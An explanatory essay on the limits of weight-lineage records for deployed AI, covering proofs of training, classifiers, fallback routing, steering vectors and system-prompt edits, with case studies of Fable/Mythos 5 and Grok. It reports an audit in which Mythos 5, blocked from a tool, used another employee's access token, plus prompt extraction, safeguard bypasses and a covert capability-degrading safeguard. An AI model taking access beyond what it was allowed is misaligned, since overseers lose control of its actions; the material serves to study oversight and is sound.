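# What a weight-lineage record leaves out of a deployed AI system

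## What a weight-lineage record proves, and what surrounds the weights

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It computes each piece using its weights, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Training sets these numbers. The developer usually starts with random values, runs the model over a vast body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages adjust the same weights using examples of good answers or rewards for completing tasks. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training.

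A weight-lineage record is a chain of proofs or signed statements showing how a model's weights were produced, stage by stage, from a base checkpoint. A hospital may need one to confirm that a model learned only from records it had permission to use. A regulator may need one to confirm how much computing went into a training run. The European Union's AI Act uses that quantity as a threshold, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, points out that enforcement relies on the developer's own report.

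People who use a model, however, deal with a deployed system, which is the weights plus everything else that shapes what a user receives. The rest includes written instructions, documents, filters, settings and ordinary software, and the operator can change any of them without retraining the model or telling anyone. This raises the questions of how much of a deployed system's behaviour a record of the weights can account for, and whether such a record should also cover the rest.

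### Hashes, commitments, proofs and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always yields the same hash, changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same hash. A developer who publishes a checkpoint's hash commits to that exact checkpoint without releasing it.

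A commitment does the same job and also conceals the contents. In the simplest version, the developer mixes a random string, the salt, into the file before hashing it, and keeps the salt private. The salt is important for a short text such as a two-line instruction, because an outsider with the bare hash could try likely wordings until one matched, though it hardly matters for a file of billions of numbers. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires its commitments to be binding, so that nobody can later open a commitment to a different value, and hiding, so that a commitment reveals nothing about its contents. For a collection of documents, the usual device is a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. About twenty hashes are then enough to show that a particular document belongs to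 a collection of a million.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Similarly, a ledger in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one makes tampering detectable, because altering an old entry breaks all the later ones, but it doesn't show that the entries are true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this type, which lists the documents used and a commitment to the updated weights at each recorded step. An auditor can check that the ledger is intact and consistent, but according to the paper, those checks do not establish that the training was done correctly.

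Zero-knowledge proofs exist for that harder job. A prover convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sets out the method for neural networks. It begins by rewriting the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover commits to all the intermediate values and then shows that they satisfy the equations. Much of a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, so most of the proof relies on a technique for checking sums. In each round, the verifier issues a random challenge, the prover replies with a short polynomial, and the problem halves in size, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input and output pair appears in a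 table of permitted pairs.

A cheat has only a tiny chance of succeeding. In the system of Liao and colleagues, a false sum passes the check with probability at most m × d ÷ |F|, where m is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the count of available numbers, about 2 to the power 254. The main weakness is that producing a proof takes far longer than the original computation, although checking it takes seconds or less.

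Remote attestation is a kind of evidence that takes less computation and has a different basis for trust. Some processors can run a program in a protected environment that even the machine's own operating system can't access. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash, and someone elsewhere can check the signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown for running a language model this way at under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights, and near zero for larger ones. Whoever relies on the attestation must trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the building, since current server designs gave up much of their resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Software bugs have also defeated these designs. One flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations without touching the hardware. An attestation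 also only identifies the program that the chip loaded, and isn't evidence that the program is any good.

### Linking one checkpoint to the next

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer show that a model was "trained correctly on a committed dataset", in the words of Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, while revealing nothing more about the model or the data. A chain of such proofs works as follows. Write w(0) for the base weights and w(i) for the weights after stage i. Each stage applies a stated procedure T(i), which specifies the error measure, the update rule and the learning rate, to committed data D(i):

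w(i+1) = T(i)[ w(i), D(i) ]

The developer publishes commitments to w(i), w(i+1) and D(i), with a proof that the hidden values satisfy the equation. The next stage must start from the same commitment to w(i+1), which prevents the developer from proving one stage honestly and then starting the next from a different checkpoint. The last commitment is to w(n), the weights the operator says it has deployed.

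Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built a version of this for individual training steps. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, a Merkle root for the dataset and a hash of a manifest that lists data sources, licences, preprocessing code and training settings. A sampler then draws each batch of examples, either from a public seed, which lets anyone recompute the choice, or privately, with a proof that every hidden example belongs to the committed dataset. For each step, the developer proves that the batch was admissible, that the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) were computed correctly from it, and that the update followed the declared rule. This proof also links the hash of the model before the step to the hash after it. The system combines the step proofs into one certificate per pass through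 the data, then combines those certificates into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds.

Graphics chips train models in floating point, with rounding at every operation, but most proof systems need exact whole numbers. Akgül and colleagues therefore prove a fixed-point approximation and state how large the errors may be. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof concerns a different computation from the one the chips performed. They consider that tolerable for checking a model's answer but not for checking its training, where the aim is to establish what the hardware actually did.

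Developers often treat their training procedures as trade secrets, but proofs of training generally do not hide them, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), because the public checking algorithm essentially encodes the procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the specification private and publishing only its hash.

Even a perfect chain can show only that particular weights came from particular data by a particular method. It cannot show that the data was good or that the resulting model behaves well. Showing that a server is running w(n) at this moment takes separate evidence, such as a proof of inference that ties one answer to one set of committed weights.

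### What current systems can prove

Most of the progress has come in fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, and particularly in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps, each on one training example, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step on one data-centre chip took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 for the largest. Generating the commitments took a further 156 to 554 seconds, and checking took less than four. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about a thousand times the duration of the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving ten thousand steps one after another would take 29 days, not counting the commitments. Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step, but this is hard to compare with the other times because Xia and colleagues'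 table of work in the field lists the size of the model as not reported.

Proving full training is much further off. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves ordinary gradient descent one iteration at a time. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per iteration on VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by present standards, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

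Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving something else. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, an auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed weights predict them. The auditor picks the passages after the commitment because a developer who knew them in advance could tune the model to them. For a model of 13 billion weights, the operations they timed took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the original training had lasted. The proof is useful evidence of what a checkpoint can do, but it gives no evidence of where the checkpoint came from, so it cannot serve as a link in a lineage.

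Spot checks reduce the computation needed for verification. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update in a signed chain, then replays a random sample of the updates. The method was tested on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a 2-billion-weight model split across two chips, the kind of setup in which the method performs best, replaying 1% of updates increased training time by at most 19%. Because only a sample is replayed, the assurance is statistical. If each update independently has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who falsifies a single update escapes that check 99% of the time, and one who falsifies 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. The fast version also depends on the developer being unable to forge or tamper with deliberately obscured software running on the developer's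 own machines, which is a weaker basis for trust than pure cryptography.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining these ideas for the largest models. In their design, the developer commits to intermediate values during training, while a device on the network independently hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks random entries for the developer to prove. If a deviation affects 1% of entries, checking 4,605 of them will almost certainly catch it, since the chance of missing it is 0.99 to the power 4,605, or about 10 to the power −20. They estimate that the design would add 2 to 10% overhead for a 405-billion-weight model and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the design yet, and they list thirteen open problems. One is proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, for a model of at least a million weights.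 They say this has never been demonstrated, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of Liao and colleagues' system; perhaps they mean full training in native floating point.

The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts architectures, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, and reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards. Both matter a lot for current models. Anyone assembling a lineage record for a leading model today would have to rely on signed statements for most of the chain, with proofs for a few links at best.

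### One request through a deployed system

Suppose the proofs were complete, and a customer asks an airline's chat assistant whether last week's ticket is refundable. The steps that follow and their order vary by product, but a typical path looks like this.

The airline's software receives the message first and puts a system prompt in front of it. These standing instructions might tell the model to discuss only bookings and never to promise compensation. The software also adds the earlier turns of the conversation, perhaps shortened or summarised if they are long. A search step finds the most relevant passages in the retrieval corpus, here the airline's fare rules, and adds them to the input. The result is one long text in which the customer's message is a single line.

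Next, an input classifier, a separate model trained to spot abuse or forbidden subjects, screens the text and can block or redirect the request. A router may then choose which of several models should answer, sending easy questions to one that costs less to run. The chosen model turns the text into probabilities for the next piece of output, and the serving software picks a piece according to sampling settings such as temperature, which governs how often it picks a less likely one. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

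Answering the customer requires the booking record, so the model outputs a request to call a tool. The agent software, the program that manages the model's context and tools, looks up the booking, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. An output classifier then checks the draft answer, a few sentences about a refund, and either lets it through to the customer or replaces it with a refusal.

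Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, write a model as a function LLM(W, p), which takes weights W and a prompt p and returns a response. That is a fair description of the model. For the airline's assistant, p needs unpacking and the function needs more arguments:

response = F( **weights**, system prompt, conversation history, retrieved passages, input classifier, routing rule, sampling settings, tools and their results, agent software, output classifier, serving software, user's message, random draw )

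The training chain fixes the argument in bold. Everything else on the list can change while the chain stays exactly as it was.

Some of the arguments include trained models with their own weights, such as each classifier and every model the router can choose. One product may therefore need several lineage records and a way to tell which of them applies to a given answer. Serving software can also change the bold term itself. An operator may compress the weights by rounding them to fewer digits, which saves money but produces a file that no longer matches the committed one. Xia and colleagues list undisclosed compression among the deviations that users can hardly detect from outside. Even identical files can produce different results. Allen and colleagues explain that chips add long columns of rounded numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the total.

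Namazi and colleagues observe that approving a document collection for retrieval gives no assurance about what the model learned in training. A training record also gives no assurance about the documents, so the airline could have a flawless record and still have last year's fare rules in its search index.

### Three meanings of "how much is covered"

Someone who asks how much of the system a lineage record covers could be asking about inputs, behaviour or time.

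The record fixes one of the thirteen arguments of F listed above. A list of which components have a commitment and which have none is more useful than a coverage figure of one thirteenth, because the number of arguments depends on how finely the inputs are divided. The sampling settings, for example, could count as one item or six.

It is harder to draw conclusions about behaviour from a weight-lineage record. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, which arguably makes them more important than any other item and is a strong reason to keep such records. But the chain establishes only the function LLM(W, ·). The operator chooses most of the function's input, and the user receives the output for that particular input after the classifiers have acted on it. When Allen and colleagues describe what a user would want to verify, they write Output = Program(Input),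 and their example of the program is "a properly trained and deployed AI system", which includes much more than a file of weights. How much the output changes when the operator changes the other arguments is an empirical question, and the effect could be tiny for one task and enormous for another.

A lineage record showing that w(5) came from w(4) will still be true in ten years, but it holds as a description of a service only until the operator makes a change. The operator might swap the weights behind an unchanged product name, or keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt. A silent update is a change of either sort that affects behaviour and that the operator does not disclose with a named version and a date. After a silent update, the record is still valid but describes less of what users are getting, and nobody can tell this from the record alone.

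### Why no single percentage exists

The behavioural question can't be answered with a single number, such as weights accounting for 70% of what a system does and prompts for 20%. An invented example shows why. Suppose a tester runs two sets of weights, A and B, with each of two system prompts, P and Q, on the same list of harmful requests and records how often the system refuses.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Change from P to Q |
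|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 90% | 40% | −50 points |
| Weights B | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Change from A to B | −10 points | +30 points | |

The effect of the prompt depends on the weights. Switching from prompt P to prompt Q lowers the refusal rate by 50 points with weights A and by 10 points with weights B. The direction of the weights' effect also depends on the prompt, since moving from A to B lowers the refusal rate under P and raises it under Q.

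The problem gets worse when someone tries to assign credit. Suppose an operator replaces weights A and prompt Q, which refuse 40% of the time, with weights B and prompt P, which refuse 80%, an increase of 40 percentage points. If the weights change first, they add 30 points and the prompt adds 10. If the prompt changes first, it adds 50 points and the new weights then subtract 10. The weights' share of the improvement is therefore 75% in the first order and minus 25% in the second, even though both start and end with the same systems.

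Analysis of variance is the standard statistical method for dividing up a table like this. With the four cells weighted equally, it attributes about 7% of the variation to the weights, 64% to the prompts and 29% to the interaction, which belongs to neither alone because it arises only when particular weights meet a particular prompt. The other two shares depend on which prompts and weights are in the table and on the equal weighting. If nine-tenths of real traffic used prompt P and the cells were weighted to match, the shares would be different. Nobody has a list of all the prompts an operator might write, so there is no natural table to start from.

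An evaluator can still make a narrower measurement by holding the weights fixed, changing one other component and recording how much behaviour changes on a named test. In the example, the result is 50 points for weights A, these two prompts and this list of requests. Getting the figure for weights B would require running the test again.

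## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products from one set of weights

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer networks and critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the safety and capability tests for the release, describes the two products as configurations of one new model that share the same underlying weights. They differ in their safeguards. Fable has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, some of which Anthropic lifted for Mythos.

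A weight-lineage record for Fable would therefore be identical to one for Mythos. This makes the pair a good test of what such a record leaves out, because any difference between the two products must come from something other than the weights. More than two products use these weights. At launch, Anthropic also announced a programme for biologists that offers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

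### What happens when a classifier fires

At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting one model's answers to train a competing model. Within days, Anthropic added work on frontier AI systems to the list, replacing a less visible safeguard.

The classifiers screen a user's message before Fable 5 answers it. If none fires, Fable replies as usual. If one does, the outcome depends on how the user reached the model. In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, the software passes the request to the most recent model in Anthropic's Opus line, which in June was Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Developers usually connect through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. By default, the API returns a refusal labeled with the type of risk. The developer can then retry the request on another model, or turn on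 automatic fallback so that Anthropic's servers retry it.

A classifier can also fire while Fable is partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the fallback model then continues from the text already written if the developer has switched on fallback and is streaming the answer. A single reply can therefore contain sentences from two sets of weights. For about an hour after the switch, the servers normally send new messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so Opus may answer a harmless question because of something the user asked earlier.

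Opus 4.8 has its own weights and training history, so an answer sold under the name Fable 5 could come from either of two lineages. The API response names the model that answered, which is enough for a developer who trusts Anthropic's label, but the label can be easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside testers' difficulties, reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to work out which model had done which task.

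The second lineage can also change, because Anthropic promises in the system card to use the most recent Opus model. By 7 August, when Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5. The same question could have triggered the classifier in both June and August and been answered by two different sets of weights, neither of them Fable's. Developers who choose the default fallback get whichever model Anthropic recommends for that type of refusal, and Anthropic doesn't publish each model's routing in its API's model listings. They can instead name up to three fallback models themselves. Other companies also route requests among several models under one name.

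### How much difference the classifiers make

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in the rest. The test scores Anthropic (2026) published for both products mostly agree with this. The Fable scores include answers from Opus 4.8 wherever a classifier fired.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
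|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software fixes) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Terminal-Bench is the exception. A classifier fired in 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 then took over for the rest of the task. If the classifiers had picked tasks at random and Opus had done as well on them as it usually does, the combined score would have been 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder for Opus, or taking over another model's half-finished work may be difficult. With only 89 tasks in the test, the gap could also be due to chance.

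The gap is much larger in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers sent that work to Opus. The lineage record would not show this difference, even though it's the main reason for selling two products.

Outside testers also found that the trigger rate depended heavily on the questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports fallback on about 8% of tasks in a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. Another company, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. With Opus answering the questions Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted each refusal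 as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Each score correctly describes a system a customer could buy, the first with fallback switched on and the second with it off.

### What classifiers add to a fixed model

Two papers by Anthropic researchers measure the protection that classifiers provide and its drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers based on a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about which content to permit and which to restrict. The researchers used language models to generate training examples from these rules, then trained two classifiers. One screened the user's input, and the other checked the output as the main model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

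In an automated test with 10,000 prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. The classifiers also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that reduced both computing and refusals. A lightweight check screens all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system used one-fortieth of the computing of the paper's own baseline, which applied the more intensive kind of classifier to all traffic, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. The evidence on attacks comes from more than 1,700 hours in which people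 tried to defeat the system.

Fable's rate of just under 5% is much higher than 0.05%, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts traffic. Most of the difference probably comes from Anthropic's choices about what to block. The earlier classifiers looked for a narrow range of dangerous content, whereas Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any previous model.

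An operator can alter which requests a product's safeguards catch by changing a classifier, without changing the main model. Anthropic did this twice that summer. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both products after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

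Anthropic announced both changes, with dates. But a programmer who used Fable 5 in early June and again in July got a noticeably different product under the same name the second time.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, says that these two models also share identical weights. Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, but it lets all users do one type of cybersecurity work, searching source code for vulnerabilities. Its safeguards are triggered by mistake less often than Fable 5's were at launch, though still more often than those of Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.1 still has a fallback, and Anthropic's developer guide *Fallback credit* lists Opus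 4.8 and Opus 5 among the models permitted to take over from it.

A third product, Claude Security, now runs on the 5.1 weights. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws. All of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, but not all of them can access Mythos 5.1 directly.

For the versions released on 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model and attributes the difference between them to Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

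### The safeguard that users could not see

The first version of the June system card described a different type of safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *10th June 2026* before Anthropic replaced it. If a user asked for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the software for large training runs or designing specialised chips, the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model, and the user would not be told.

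The passage gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples, so there may have been other methods. It didn't specify which methods Fable used at launch. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected strongly. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API users would receive a reason. Willison (2026), in *11th June 2026*, quotes the company's apology in the magazine Wired, where it said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, puts the time from mistake to reversal at less than 48 hours.

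The change log in Anthropic's revised card of 11 June records the replacement, but the card no longer lists the three methods and refers only to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The fullest public description of what the safeguard could do to the model therefore remains available in other people's quotations.

The policy was public from the first day, in a 319-page document, but users couldn't see whether it had affected a particular answer. A researcher who received poor advice on a training run couldn't have known whether it was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate handicap, and a lineage record for the weights wouldn't have helped.

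### Where weights end and the system begins

Prompt modification is the easiest of the three methods to classify because it changes only the text that goes into the model.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers that the serving software adds to the activations at a chosen layer to push the model towards or away from some behaviour. Suppose a layer computes its activations h from an input x using a table of weights W and a list of constants b, which are also weights:

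h = Wx + b

Adding a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength α, gives

h + αv = Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is what the layer would have computed if someone had edited the weights, replacing b with b + αv. The model therefore behaves exactly as it would with a different weights file, even though the file hasn't changed and its hash still matches the last commitment in the training chain.

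Parameter-efficient fine-tuning creates the same problem. Its best-known form is low-rank adaptation, whose small set of additional weights is called an adapter. If A and B are the adapter's two small tables of numbers, then

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

An operator can add BA to the original weights and save a new file, as on the left, which changes the hash. Or the serving software can keep the adapter separate and add its contribution while the model runs, as on the right. Both methods give the same results apart from rounding, but the second leaves the committed file unchanged. It also lets the operator load the adapter for some requests and not others.

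A lineage record could therefore describe the weight file accurately and still mislead readers about the model. Whoever writes the record has to decide what counts as weights. If the term covers only the main file, the record will omit both adapters and steering vectors. Under a broader definition, an adapter clearly belongs in the record, since it consists of numbers learned in training. Steering vectors are a less clear case, because an operator can produce one without training, for example by comparing the activations from two contrasting sets of texts. The safest approach would be to list every adapter and steering vector in use, and to say so when there are none.

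Activation probes raise a different difficulty. A probe reads the model's activations, h, and calculates a score, typically u·h + c, where u and c are learned in training. A high score might block an answer or send it for closer inspection. Cunningham and colleagues combine probes with separate classifiers because the main model has already computed the activations, so reading them takes very little extra compute.

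A probe is a classifier that reads h without changing it, unlike a steering vector, so the model's computation stays the same. But a probe works only with the weights it was trained for. If the operator retrains the model, the activations take on different meanings, and the old probe may fail without any obvious sign. A record of a probe would therefore need to include the checkpoint it was trained for.

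Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much these modifications can matter even when the underlying weights stay the same. Early prototypes of the invisible safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what the company calls apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model.

### Is Fable as well aligned as Mythos?

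Anthropic based a claim about Fable 5's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends) on the weights it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them cause harm, similar to the level in Opus 4.8. The company wrote that because Fable 5 is the same underlying model, its level of alignment "will be similar".

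The main evidence was an automated audit. One AI model played the part of users and set up difficult situations, and another scored the tested model's responses. Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations on each model it compared. It tested Mythos 5 by itself, and acknowledges in the system card that the results don't capture the effect of Fable's safeguards or of switching between models.

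To fill part of the gap, Anthropic ran a smaller audit of Fable with its classifiers and fallback switched on, with about 440 investigations per model and covering only attempts at misuse. Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 and other recent models, but it fell back to Opus in over half of the conversations. The result reflects well on the product, but it's weak evidence for the claim about alignment, because Anthropic didn't run Mythos under the same conditions and a test of misuse reveals little about whether a model deceives people or acts recklessly on its own initiative.

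The argument from shared weights is strong for requests that no classifier flags. If the system prompt, tools and settings are also the same, the two products compute the same probabilities for every piece of text, apart from rounding. Fable will therefore share any tendency to mislead users that Mythos shows on ordinary requests. In one audit, Mythos 5 was blocked from using a tool for submitting code, so it took another employee's access token and used that to submit the code. Fable would be just as likely to do this unless a classifier flagged the request.

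The argument fails for requests that a classifier flags, because Opus writes those answers. Fable's overall alignment is still similar to Mythos's in these cases, but only because Opus 4.8 happened to score about the same when Anthropic tested it separately. If Opus had been much worse, nobody could have learned that from the shared weights. The later change to Opus 5 was probably an improvement, but this also had to be measured. Anthropic's September card ranks Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and ahead of Mythos 5.

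The invisible safeguard would have weakened the argument further, because it could alter Fable's computation while Fable was still the model answering. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem. According to the change log, the company deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard because it was no longer relevant.

System prompts also limit the inference. The June card reports that the new model had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai, and said it would work on the underlying problem in training for future models. A company that builds a product on the same weights with its own system prompt can't assume it has the fix. The September card describes a similar effect in version 5.1, which handled harmful requests better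 with the safety instructions from the claude.ai prompt.

Fable and Mythos have the same training data, training compute and knowledge cutoff. Tests of Mythos also give a reasonable estimate of the most that Fable's weights could do with the same tools if every classifier failed. But these tests can't predict how often Fable will refuse a request, how well it will perform in a restricted subject or how easily someone could misuse it, because those depend on the classifiers and the fallback model. Anthropic has changed both since June.

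The danger from theft is also the same for both products. The system card warns that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. A thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable would have Mythos, because the classifiers are separate programs and could be left behind.

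## Grok's edited system prompts in 2025

Fable and Mythos differ mainly because of classifiers, which are also trained models. A few lines of plain text can also greatly change a product. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, a chatbot that people on the social network X can call into a public conversation by typing @grok in a post. In February, May and July 2025, Grok's answers changed abruptly, and each time xAI blamed new lines in the system prompt.

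### How a prompt steers a fixed model

The system prompt is part of the model's input, so an operator who edits it changes the output without changing the weights. The effect can be large because developers train models to treat the system prompt as instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) explains that these instructions take precedence over what the user writes. The same prompt precedes every conversation, so one edit reaches all users at once.

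Users on X often tag Grok underneath someone else's post and ask whether it is true, or ask for a joke about it. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 169,137 such requests and Grok's replies from March to May 2025, covering 69,157 different posts. To answer, Grok needs the post in its input, so the input contains strangers' text as well as the user's question and xAI's instructions.

### February: an instruction about sources

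About a week after Grok 3's release, an X user asked it to print the instructions it followed when looking for the biggest spreader of disinformation, according to Jackson's *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”* (2025). One line was "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that the line was in Grok's instructions for web search. Grok had previously named Musk in answer to such questions, and now it left out the sources that did.

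Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Reviewers missed it before a larger update went out. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that leaving prompts open to inspection worked. His conclusion was partly fair, since a user with no special access had found the line. But the same prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against Grok accidentally including the prompt in answers.

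In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both declined to name the biggest spreader of misinformation. A shared instruction seems a more likely cause than retraining both models, but nobody outside xAI could check.

### 14 May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the @grok bot's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI called the edit unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review. xAI did not name the person or publish the wording.

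Grok began telling people about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that drew this response, including ones about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had changed its name. CNBC reproduced the behaviour. xAI then restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder (2025).

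Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the questions. An edit that changed only Grok's answers about South Africa might have lasted much longer. Grok also posted explanations of what had happened, but a model can invent these, so they are poor evidence of what the prompt contained.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and record every change to them.

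### 7 July: sixteen hours of old instructions

Over the first weekend of July, xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported complaints about the answers that followed.

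According to xAI, a separate update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July accidentally added retired instructions to Grok's input. The update changed an "upstream code path", meaning software that handles a request before the model receives it. By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and linking a Jewish surname to hatred of white people. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that when a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok answered Adolf Hitler.

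xAI noticed the replies that morning and switched the bot off in the afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. It deleted some of the posts, removed the old code and rebuilt the system. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, which means taking parts of the instructions away and seeing whether the behaviour goes with them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two asked it to match the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human".

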